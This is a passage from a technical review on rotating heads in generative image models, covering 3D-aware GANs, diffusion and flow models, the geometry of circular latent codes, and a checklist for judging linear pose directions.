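A 3D scene doesn't guarantee a constant face either, because the network in step 5 works on a flat picture and can change the expression. Chan and colleagues measured how much a smile varied as the camera moved around one head. The standard deviation was 0.069 in a basic version of EG3D and 0.031 in the full version. The full version has a discriminator that compares the picture before and after enlargement, and a mapping network that receives the camera parameters.

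### Generators that cover the full turn

EG3D's design can cover a full 360 degrees for some objects. Chan and colleagues trained it on rendered 3D models of cars, with cameras spread evenly in all directions, and got an FID of 2.75. Human heads were harder, even when the training data included photographs taken from behind.

*PanoHead* added 19,000 pictures to FFHQ: 4,000 of the backs of heads, from a collection of hairstyles, and 15,000 of heads at yaws from 60° to 180°. EG3D trained on this set could render heads from behind, but it put a second, mirrored face on the back of the head.

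The three planes make this error likely. For example, if the third coordinate runs from back to front, a point on the face at (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) and a point in the hair at (0.2, 0.1, −0.9) both project to (0.2, 0.1) on the plane that faces the viewer, so they get the same features from it. The other two planes can distinguish the points, but with few pictures from behind, the generator tends to reuse the features of the face.

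PanoHead made three changes to the design:

- **More planes.** Three parallel sheets replace each plane, so points at different depths can have different features.
- **A separate background.** A second network draws the background, and the discriminator also checks the outline of the head. Otherwise the head and background merge into one surface that looks wrong from the side.
- **Adjustable cameras.** The usual alignment needs facial landmarks, which are invisible from behind. For these pictures, a head-pose estimator and a person detector supply a rough camera position, and the generator learns a small correction to it. Without the correction, some heads had a dent in the back.

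The table shows the effect of adding the changes one at a time, with the same training pictures throughout. In step 1, the camera stayed at the front for views from behind.

| Generator | FID from behind | FID from the front |
|---|---|---|
| EG3D | 50.4 | 6.6 |
| With a separate background | 44.1 | 5.0 |
| With more planes as well | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| With adjustable cameras as well | 40.9 | 5.4 |

The extra planes barely changed the FID, but they removed the mirrored face in the example pictures. Either FID is insensitive to this error or the examples are unusually good. Views from behind were still much worse than frontal views in the final version. *PanoHead* attributes this to the variety of hairstyles and the less orderly pictures of the backs of heads.

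GRAF, StyleSDF and GIRAFFE-HD, which had to infer camera angles without labels, never produced views of the back of the head, even though they were trained on the same photographs from all sides. *PanoHead* suggests that the missing camera labels were the reason, although these generators also differ from EG3D in other ways.

*SphereHead* (2024) replaced the flat planes with planes in spherical coordinates. One of them maps directions by longitude and latitude, so the face and the back of the head have separate places on it. During training, the discriminator also sees real pictures paired with the wrong camera position, which teaches it to reject pictures that show a face when the camera is behind the head.

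A map of this kind has a seam, because longitudes of −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie on opposite edges of the map, and nothing makes the features there agree. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyPlaneHead* that this can leave visible artifacts along the seam. SphereHead covers them with a second set of planes at right angles to the first, but this makes the model larger and less efficient. HyPlaneHead instead uses a projection that shrinks the seam to a single point under the head, outside every camera's view. It also keeps three flat planes, which efficiently represent the many symmetrical parts of a head.

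### Uneven quality around the head

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs*, traced another problem to the camera parameters in step 1. Full-head generators produce better and more varied images from the view that matches these parameters than from other views. Users normally set the parameters to the front view, so faces look good, but the backs of heads have artifacts and too few hairstyles.

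Simply removing the parameters made training collapse, and the generator produced only a few kinds of image. Li and colleagues therefore replaced them with a description of the person that the image-recognition network CLIP computes from a front view. Every view of a person has the same description, so the description contains no information about the camera angle. The renderer still receives the camera position.

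This method needs many views of each person, which real collections rarely contain. Li and colleagues started from about 350,000 nearly frontal photographs and used FLUX.1 Kontext, a general image-editing model, to generate other views. After filtering out bad results, they had 11.2 million pictures that covered all directions equally.

They trained several versions on this set and measured FID from random directions. The version with camera parameters in step 1 scored 13.8, and the one with the frontal description scored 4.5. Further training with mismatched pictures, cameras and descriptions lowered the 4.5 to 3.7. A version that used a description of whichever view the picture showed, instead of the frontal one, scored 46.2, presumably because the description still reveals the angle.

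All of these versions learned from the same balanced pictures, so the differences must come from the design and training. Balanced data alone did not make every angle equally good. The final system, BalanceHead, also needed training to suppress the extra faces that occasionally appeared on the backs of heads late in training. The evidence therefore doesn't support explaining the full turn by data alone or by design alone. The scores don't show how well BalanceHead matches real heads from behind, because most of its training views are synthetic.

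*Any3DAvatar* (2026), which reconstructs a full head from one portrait, also relies on synthetic views. Part of its training data comes from generated portraits that another model converts into 3D heads. *Any3DAvatar* then renders each head from 80 positions around it, at elevations from −20° to 20°. Rendering gives the exact camera angle for every picture, including those from behind, and so avoids the labelling errors that PanoHead had to correct.

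### Straight paths in a diffusion model

The generators discussed so far are all GANs, so the limit could be specific to them. Asperti and colleagues rotated heads by moving along straight paths in the latent space of a diffusion model, where the latent code is the starting noise. They used a model trained on CelebA and did not retrain it for rotation.

To turn a particular head, they use only photographs of similar people:

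1. Select photographs that match the person's gender, age, expression and direction of lighting, at least a thousand if possible. Mirrored photographs increase the supply.
2. Fit one line for left turns and another for right turns through the average codes for different yaws.
3. Move the person's own code along the line and generate the picture.
4. Measure the yaw, and take more steps if the head hasn't turned far enough.

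Turning the head changes where shadows fall, so a vector fitted to faces lit from the left can be wrong for a face lit from the right. Asperti and colleagues, who had to label the lighting in CelebA themselves, found that lighting changed the fitted direction noticeably and that gender changed it even more. A single direction for all faces would average over these differences.

The method turns heads by up to about 30° to either side. Straight directions in StyleGAN have at least as wide a range, since Kwak and colleagues trained theirs on yaws up to 45°. The 30° turns also do not show that equal steps give equal turns, because the program keeps measuring the angle and adding steps until the head reaches the intended angle.

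Many of the failures resemble those in GANs. Faces gradually lose their individual features, and at extreme yaws the head can be deformed or lose its outline. Heads that start with a large pitch or roll may straighten up or disintegrate during the turn. Hats, microphones and glasses worn on top of the head also cause errors. Sometimes the neck or ears stay still while the face turns, as if they were part of the background.

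These results make it unlikely that the problem is unique to GANs, but they don't identify its cause. Asperti and colleagues chose the 30° limit partly because CelebA has so few strongly turned heads, so a lack of such photographs could explain this limit too. They report no measurements of identity or picture quality. Their model works at only 64×64 pixels, and a separate face-restoration network enlarges the results to 256×256, which could repair some flaws and introduce others.

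### Pose control in newer diffusion and flow models

Researchers still use linear latent directions in diffusion models, often for properties other than pose. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) adapts SeFa's idea of finding directions in a generator's weights. It computes eigenvectors from the self-attention layers, which relate different parts of an image to each other, to get directions for properties such as age, gender and smiling. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) fits linear predictors of individual facial movements in the code of a diffusion autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a diffusion generator, then adds multiples of the fitted vectors to the code. Each predictor accounts for the other facial movements, which reduces unwanted changes.

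Two recent portrait-animation systems control head pose by giving the diffusion model geometric information instead of moving a latent code along a line. One, *DeX-Portrait* (2025), turns the head's position and angles into a "ray map", an image-shaped grid with a vector at every pixel that describes how the head has moved from a standard pose. The model receives one map for the original pose and one for the target. The paper reports that the method controls rotation, position and scale precisely and preserves the person's identity over large changes of pose.

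*FG-Portrait* (2026) uses a 3D head model to calculate where each pixel in the target picture comes from in the original. The diffusion model takes these displacements as an extra input, and users can change the head pose directly. The quality of the guidance depends on the head model, whose coarse surface can miss fine expressions.

Like EG3D, both systems use ordinary geometry to handle the rotation, and the network has to learn only what the turned head looks like. A ray map calculated from a rotation is also the same after a full turn, so the angle's periodicity causes no difficulty.

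FLUX.1 Kontext, which made the training views for BalanceHead, is a flow model. Like a diffusion model, it turns noise into a picture gradually, but it learns the direction and speed of the change at each stage. Li and colleagues gave it a frontal face and a short text such as "left profile", and it generated the person from the side or from behind. It has no explicit 3D scene, so a generator evidently doesn't need one to show a head from every side. Some of the generated views had artifacts or changed the person's appearance, so Li and colleagues needed a filter. A phrase like "left profile" also specifies the angle only roughly.

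Kontext differs from StyleGAN in model type, training pictures and method of control, so its success doesn't show that flow models have better latent spaces for pose than GANs. It is a general image model, so it presumably learned from far more pictures of turned heads than FFHQ contains, and it turns heads in response to text, not along a latent direction. To isolate the effect of model type, someone would have to train a GAN and a flow model on the same photographs, fit a yaw direction in each, and record the angle at which the faces fail.

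## When a straight line can stand for an angle

Over the range of head angles found in portraits, how well a straight line can stand for an angle depends mainly on how sharply the path of latent codes bends. Angles repeat after a full turn, unlike positions along a straight line, which makes it hard to read an angle from a line over the whole circle. But portraits cover too little of the circle for this to explain the limited range of latent directions.

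### The argument from a full turn

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Turning a head by 360° restores the original picture.
2. A code that moves along a straight line never returns to its starting point.
3. Therefore no straight line can represent the full circle of angles.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow for steering, because a generator can produce the same picture from two different codes. Suppose x = n·z is a code's coordinate along the yaw direction in Z, and

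yaw = 360° × Φ(x) − 180°

where Φ(x) is the share of random codes with a coordinate below x. A coordinate of 0 gives a frontal head, 1 gives 123° and 2 gives 172°, and both ends of the line approach the back of the head. Random heads then face every direction equally often, and moving along n turns a head almost all the way round. The steps are very unequal, about 144° per unit at the front and 19° per unit at a coordinate of 2, but no view is missing.

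Reading the angle from a picture is harder. In this example, the codes for 179° and −179° are about 5.5 units apart, although the pictures differ by only 2°. The output of an encoder that estimates codes from pictures would have to jump from one end of the line to the other for that small change.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, call a representation continuous if its numbers change without jumps as the rotation changes. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) is continuous by this definition, but an angle between 0 and 2π is not, because it jumps between those two values at zero rotation.

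No other single number would pass either, if it also has to distinguish every angle. Let f(θ) be any continuous readout that returns to its starting value after a full turn, and let

h(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°)

Then h(180°) = −h(0°), so h is zero somewhere between 0° and 180°. At that angle, two opposite views have the same readout. Any angle the program reports for them is wrong by at least 90° for one of the two.

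Discontinuity is a practical problem for neural networks, which normally compute continuous functions. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to reproduce three-dimensional rotations, and discontinuous representations had mean errors up to 14 times higher than continuous ones, with errors above 170° at certain angles. They also showed that a continuous representation of every possible orientation needs at least five numbers, so yaw, pitch and roll are not enough.

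A straight line can represent any range of angles short of the full circle, because an arc that isn't closed can be straightened without cutting it. The fact that angles repeat after 360° therefore can't explain why rotating a face fails at 30° or 45°.

### Leaving a circle along its tangent

Curvature can make a straight edit inaccurate well before the circle closes. In the earlier example of codes on an arc, we can write the code for a head at yaw θ as (cos θ, sin θ), so a frontal head has the code (1, 0). The straight direction that best matches small turns from there is the tangent, (0, 1). To turn the frontal head by θ radians, an editor moves its code a distance θ along the tangent, which gives (1, θ).

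This code is off the circle. If the generator draws the head for the nearest point on the circle, the picture shows a yaw of arctan θ.

| Intended turn | Turn in the picture | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 15° | 0.03 |
| 30° | 28° | 0.13 |
| 45° | 38° | 0.27 |
| 60° | 46° | 0.45 |
| 90° | 58° | 0.86 |
| 180° | 72° | 2.30 |

Moving the code by tan θ instead of θ gives the correct angle for any θ below 90°, but no step is long enough to reach 90° itself. A 60° turn takes a step of 1.73, which leaves the code twice as far from the centre as any code on the circle.

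A real generator may respond differently to codes off the circle. But if it calculates the angle from two linear functions of the code, one for the cosine and one for the sine, a straight path can't turn the head by more than 180°. A full turn would need a path that bends around the centre.

The same geometry would be hard to notice in the yaw experiments by Nitzan and colleagues, where one unit along the direction corresponded to about 10°. A circle with that scale has a radius of 5.7 units. Moving a frontal code by two units would turn the head by 19° instead of 20°, a difference too small to see. Moving it by nine units, the most they used for their generated training faces, would turn it by 58° instead of 90°. Their measurements neither show nor rule out such a circle.

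A straight line between two distant points on a circle causes a different problem, because it cuts through the inside. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose internal codes for the days of the week form a loop. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and replaced its internal code with 50 points along a path from one day to another. The answer passed through the days in order when the path followed the loop, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when the path was straight. On the straight path, unrelated words also sometimes became more likely than any single day.

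If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, Monday and Thursday would be 154° apart, and the line between them would pass within 0.22 radii of the centre. Near the centre, a small step along the line changes the nearest day abruptly. The line between two opposite points passes through the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle. Heads at −30° and 30° are only 60° apart, and the line between them stays at least 0.87 radii from the centre, so such jumps are unlikely in ordinary portraits.

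The best local direction also turns as a code moves around a circle. At a yaw of θ the tangent is (−sin θ, cos θ), so the tangents for heads at −40° and 40° are 80° apart. Asperti and colleagues found a similar change of direction between left-facing and right-facing heads in their diffusion model. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the best linear direction likewise differs between regions of a language model's activation space.

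### A nearly perfect fit to part of a circle

Reading a yaw from a circular code with a straight line is more forgiving than steering along one. If the angles are evenly spread to both sides of the front, the best linear readout uses only the coordinate sin θ, because cos θ has the same value for left and right turns. For angles between −a and a, in radians, the share of the variation in yaw that a straight line accounts for is

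R² = [(sin a − a cos a)/a]² / [(a²/3)(1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a))]

The numerator is the squared covariance between yaw and its sine, and the denominator is the product of their variances.

| Range of yaw | R² | Typical error | Readout at the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±45° | 0.999 | 0.7° | 43° |
| ±90° | 0.986 | 6.2° | 73° |
| ±135° | 0.90 | 24° | 67° |
| ±180° | 0.61 | 65° | 0° |

Over a half circle, the straight line still accounts for 98.6% of the variation, though it gives 73° for a full profile, which is actually 90°. Over the full circle, it can't distinguish a head at 30° from one at 150°, or the front of a head from the back, because the two angles in each pair have the same sine.

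The R² of 0.92 that Nitzan and colleagues found on faces is lower than a perfect half circle would give, so it doesn't rule out a circle. Most of the scatter must come from other causes, such as differences between people and errors in the pose estimates. On a circle with a radius of 5.7 units, a head at 40° would be 3.7 units from the boundary, compared with 4 on a straight line. This would shift the estimated angle by about 3°, less than the typical error for a single face.

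### Finer detail and shorter arcs

A circle is the simplest closed path, but the codes for a turning head could follow a more complicated one. Any smooth closed path can be written as a Fourier series:

w(θ) = c + Σₖ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here c, aₖ and bₖ are fixed vectors. The terms with k = 1 are the first harmonic, which completes one cycle per full turn of the head. The third harmonic completes three cycles, so it bends as much in 10° as the first does in 30°.

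Suppose each harmonic traces its own circle with radius rₖ, at right angles to the others. After a small turn, the distance between the tangent and the correct code is about

(θ²/2) × √(Σₖ k⁴rₖ²)

with θ in radians. The factor k⁴ gives even weak higher harmonics a large effect. With a first harmonic of radius 1 alone, the tangent is 0.136 away from the correct code at 30°. Adding a third harmonic of radius 0.3 brings the same error at about 18°, although this harmonic accounts for only 8% of the variation over a full turn. A principal component analysis could easily dismiss it as a minor component.

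Higher harmonics are useful to a generator that has to draw details which change quickly with the angle. An ear that comes into view over 20° can't follow a single slow wave. They also help a linear readout, because a weighted sum of several waves can stay straight for longer than one. For small angles,

θ ≈ (4/3) sin θ − (1/6) sin 2θ

For a head at 60°, this readout gives 58°, while sin θ alone, converted from radians to degrees, gives 50°. The same detail can therefore make the angle easier to read from the latent code and the tangent less useful for steering. An accurate linear readout over a wide arc is not evidence that a straight edit will work over the same arc.

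### The path of a turning point

There is a geometrical reason to expect sines and cosines when a head turns. Take a point on the head that is x to the right of the vertical axis of rotation and z in front of it. Seen from above, it lies at a distance r from the axis and at an angle φ from the front, so x = r sin φ and z = r cos φ. Turning the head by θ adds θ to the angle, and the new horizontal position is

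x′ = r sin(φ + θ) = r sin φ cos θ + r cos φ sin θ = x cos θ + z sin θ

If the camera is far enough away to ignore perspective, x′ is also the point's horizontal position in the picture, up to scale. The point's height doesn't change. A list of the positions of all such points therefore traces an ellipse as the head turns, with no harmonics above the first.

The tangent replaces cos θ with 1 and sin θ with θ. Suppose the outer corners of the eyes are 9 cm apart and the tip of the nose is 10 cm in front of the axis.

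| Yaw | Correct distance between the eyes | Distance on the tangent | Correct shift of the nose | Shift on the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 7.8 cm | 9 cm | 5.0 cm | 5.2 cm |
| 45° | 6.4 cm | 9 cm | 7.1 cm | 7.9 cm |
| 60° | 4.5 cm | 9 cm | 8.7 cm | 10.5 cm |

The nose moves by nearly the right amount up to 45°, but the face is clearly too wide by then. A viewer could easily mistake the extra width for a change of identity. The face should narrow by the same amount whether the head turns left or right, so a single vector can't produce the narrowing.

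These errors are in the positions of facial features, and a straight line in W does not necessarily produce them, because StyleGAN's nonlinear generator can turn equal steps in the latent code into curved movements in the image. Real features also follow the formula only approximately, because alignment shifts and rescales the face and a nearby camera adds perspective.

Haas, Graßhof and Brandt (2022), in *Controllable GAN Synthesis Using Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion*, used this geometry to steer StyleGAN. They built a 3D model of the face from landmarks in generated pictures, using a camera model without perspective, and trained a network to predict the head's angles and shape from the latent code. Inverting this network near a given code gives the change in the code needed for a small rotation. This change depends on the starting code, so a series of small rotations can follow a curved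 path. Their method can also change roll, but only in generators trained on unaligned photographs, such as a version of StyleGAN3. *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) found that roll in StyleGAN3 depends mainly on the codes for the first two layers, and that changing the second layer's code also changes the shape of the face and the eyes.

### Appearance models and hidden features

Researchers were fitting sines and cosines to head pose long before StyleGAN. An appearance model describes a face by a short list of numbers c, from which it calculates both the positions of landmarks and the brightness of the skin between them. The landmark positions and brightness values are linear in c:

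x = x̄ + Qₛc and g = ḡ + Q_g c

Here x̄ and ḡ are averages, and Qₛ and Q_g are fixed matrices. A straight path in c therefore moves every landmark in a straight line at constant speed, so c must follow a curve for the head to turn correctly.

Cootes, Wheeler and colleagues (2000), in *Coupled-View Active Appearance Models*, used the curve

c(θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos θ + c₂ sin θ

and found the three vectors by regression on photographs whose head angles they knew to within about 10°. Cootes and Taylor (2004), in *Statistical Models of Appearance for Computer Vision*, explain that this formula is accurate for landmark positions when perspective is negligible, and found it acceptable for the full list c.

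To read the angle of a new face, the method finds the multiples of c₁ and c₂ that best account for c − c₀. These multiples estimate cos θ and sin θ, and an arctangent converts them into an angle. Cootes and colleagues found the result accurate to about 5°. To turn the face to an angle α, they kept the part of c that the curve doesn't account for and moved the rest:

new c = old c + c(α) − c(θ)

The added vector depends on both the starting and final angles, unlike a multiple of a fixed latent direction. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses the same construction to move a language model's internal code around the days of the week, but replaces the ellipse with a smooth closed curve through the seven days' average codes.

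Even with the right kind of curve, one appearance model couldn't cover a half turn. A model trained on nearly frontal faces worked for yaws up to about 45°. Beyond that, some landmarks disappeared behind the face, and the model couldn't represent missing landmarks. In *View-Based Appearance Models*, Cootes therefore uses five models to cover the range from profile to profile, two of them mirror images of others. In the version that Cootes and Taylor describe, the frontal model covers yaws up to 40°, the half-profile models 40° to 60°, and the profile models 60° to 110°.

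Cootes and Taylor used the models to follow turning heads in 15 new image sequences of people from the training set, switching between models as the heads turned. They lost track in only one sequence. To predict a person's profile from a frontal view, they learned a linear relation between the parts of the two lists that describe the person. This required photographs of both views, some of which they took with a mirror beside the head to capture both at once.

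In these results, the path already curved, following a sine and a cosine, so the limit near 45° came from features becoming hidden, not from curvature. StyleGAN has no fixed list of landmarks and can learn to draw one eye instead of two, so its limit may have a different cause, even though the angles are similar.

Hidden features also add harmonics. On a round head, a mark 50° to the right of the nose disappears when the head turns more than 40° to the right. If the mark takes up less of the picture as it turns away, the area it covers follows a cosine until it reaches zero and stays there. For a mark at the centre, this gives

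max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2) cos θ + (2/(3π)) cos 2θ − (2/(15π)) cos 4θ + …

The series has infinitely many terms because the curve has a corner where the mark disappears. Describing how the image changes during a smooth rotation can therefore require many harmonics, even though every point on the head moves in a circle.

### Cars seen from every side

Photographs of cars, unlike portraits, show all sides, so they are a better test of whether a line can represent a full turn. Nitzan and colleagues tested their readout on cars with a left-or-right boundary and a StyleGAN2 trained on car photographs. The readout predicted yaw better than SSV, a competing method, at every number of labelled photographs they tried. But they removed all test pictures with a yaw beyond 90° in either direction, so the test did not cover a full turn.

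They don't explain why they kept only half the circle, but doing so avoids the angles where a linear readout would have to fail. If distance from the boundary followed the sine of the yaw, a car at 150° would have the same distance as one at 30°. Over that half circle, a line could still reach an R² of 0.986. The test therefore shows that the method extends to a new kind of object over a wide arc, but it doesn't cover the full circle.

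Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Image GANs meet Differentiable Rendering for Inverse Graphics*, found that StyleGAN's car generator can show cars from all the way around. It has 16 layers, and the first four set the viewpoint. When they kept the codes for these layers fixed and randomised the rest, they got different cars from the same viewpoint. They chose 39 such viewpoint codes by hand, covering a full turn and camera elevations from about 0° to 30°, and spent one minute sorting them into 12 directions 30° apart.

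They used these pictures to train a network that reconstructs cars in 3D, and let training correct the rough camera angles. As a check, they trained a second network from more accurate starting angles, which took three to four hours to prepare. The two sets of cameras ended up almost the same, with average differences of 1.43° in the rotation axis and 0.42° in the rotation angle.

A table of 39 codes doesn't test whether a line connects them. It does show that StyleGAN can learn every side of an object and that the same viewpoint code works for many different cars. For continuous control, Zhang and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to convert a camera position into 144 of the 2,048 numbers in the first four layers' codes, then trained StyleGAN further. The further training made the cars more consistent as they turned.

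Zhang and colleagues selected the 144 numbers that correlated most strongly with the viewpoint, but they don't specify how they handled the jump from 360° to 0°. If they treated the 12 directions as plain numbers from 0 to 330, a number that follows the sine of the angle would have a correlation of magnitude 0.76, while one that follows the cosine would have only 0.2. The selection could then leave out the cosine, one of the two coordinates needed to describe a circle. Fitting a sine and a cosine to the 39 codes would show whether they form a ring, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a fit.

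Although the car generator could show every side of a car, they found no viewpoint code that showed one from high above, which they attribute to the training photographs. The horse generator also lacked views from high above, and its horses moved their legs slightly as the viewpoint changed.

Two other methods give the camera angle to the generator directly. *Ray Conditioning* (2023) supplies a viewing ray for each pixel and turns cars through 360° without a 3D model of the car, provided the training photographs cover all sides. *RGBD-GAN* (2019) trained generators on a range of 120° for faces and 360° for cars. On the same rendered cars, its StyleGAN version rotated consistently but its PGGAN version covered only 180°, so training on all angles doesn't guarantee a full turn. The front and back of a car look similar in outline, which may have let the PGGAN version reuse half of the circle.

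### Reading a viewpoint without controlling it

The clearest recent evidence for circular codes comes from *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026), which studied eight pretrained vision models, including four diffusion models. The pictures show two objects on a floor. The camera moves around the objects while their centres stay at the same two pixels, so a model can't get the viewing direction from their positions in the image.

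In each model, Ding subtracted the features of one object from those of the other and removed the average for each camera path. In the remainder, the viewing direction α appeared as (cos α, sin α) in a plane. The same plane worked for scenes Ding had not used to fit it, and accounted for 41% to 87% of the variation, depending on the model.

A linear readout of the cosine and sine also worked at new camera positions. In seven of the eight models, the average error was 6° to 8° at positions well away from those used for fitting. A network that used only the measured shapes of the objects and shadows was as accurate as these readouts at familiar positions, but its error rose to 63° at the distant ones.

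Ding warns that finding such a plane within one scene is weak evidence, because any smooth periodic feature has a first harmonic. One plane also works across many scenes, which is more informative, but this did not hold for scanned household objects, where each pair had its own plane and there was no common one.

Ding also tried to steer one of the diffusion models, PixArt-α, by moving its features around the plane. The edits changed the objects' material, the shadows and the texture of the floor, but the viewpoint moved by at most 7° when the requested turn was 90° or 180°. The edits applied only to the parts of the code that describe the two objects, while the floor, shadows and background also determine the viewpoint. StyleGAN's latent code affects the whole picture, so this failure may not occur there. But the result shows that a readout that has the right circular form and is accurate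 at new camera positions may still give no control over the viewpoint.

### Checking a proposed direction

Anyone who wants to use a straight direction for an angle can check six things.

1. **How long is the arc?** For a circular code, a straight readout has a typical error of about 1° over ±45° and 6° over ±90°. For a full turn, the readout should predict the cosine and sine separately and calculate the angle from both.

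2. **How much does the path bend?** Three codes for the same face, at −θ, 0 and θ, are enough for an estimate. The ratio |w(θ) + w(−θ) − 2w(0)| / |w(θ) − w(−θ)| is zero for equal steps along a straight line. For a circle it is tan(θ/2), which is 0.09 at 10° and 0.27 at 30°. Averaging the two vectors over many faces before taking their lengths reduces the encoder's random errors.

3. **Are there higher harmonics?** A ratio above tan(θ/2) suggests that there are. In the earlier example with a weak third harmonic, it is 0.19 at 10°, about twice the value for a circle. An editor should then recalculate the direction after smaller turns.

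4. **What disappears or comes into view?** A direction fitted while both eyes are visible contains no information about how the far eye disappears. The editor should fit and test separate directions on either side of such a change.

5. **Do the training photographs cover the target angle?** If they contain almost no profiles, bending the path is unlikely to produce good ones. The count should cover combinations of yaw and pitch, because a generator may have seen each angle separately but not both together.

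6. **Is the direction for readout or steering?** A readout needs a test on new photographs at the angles of interest. Steering needs a measurement of the angle in each edited picture, along with a check that the face is still realistic and still shows the same person.
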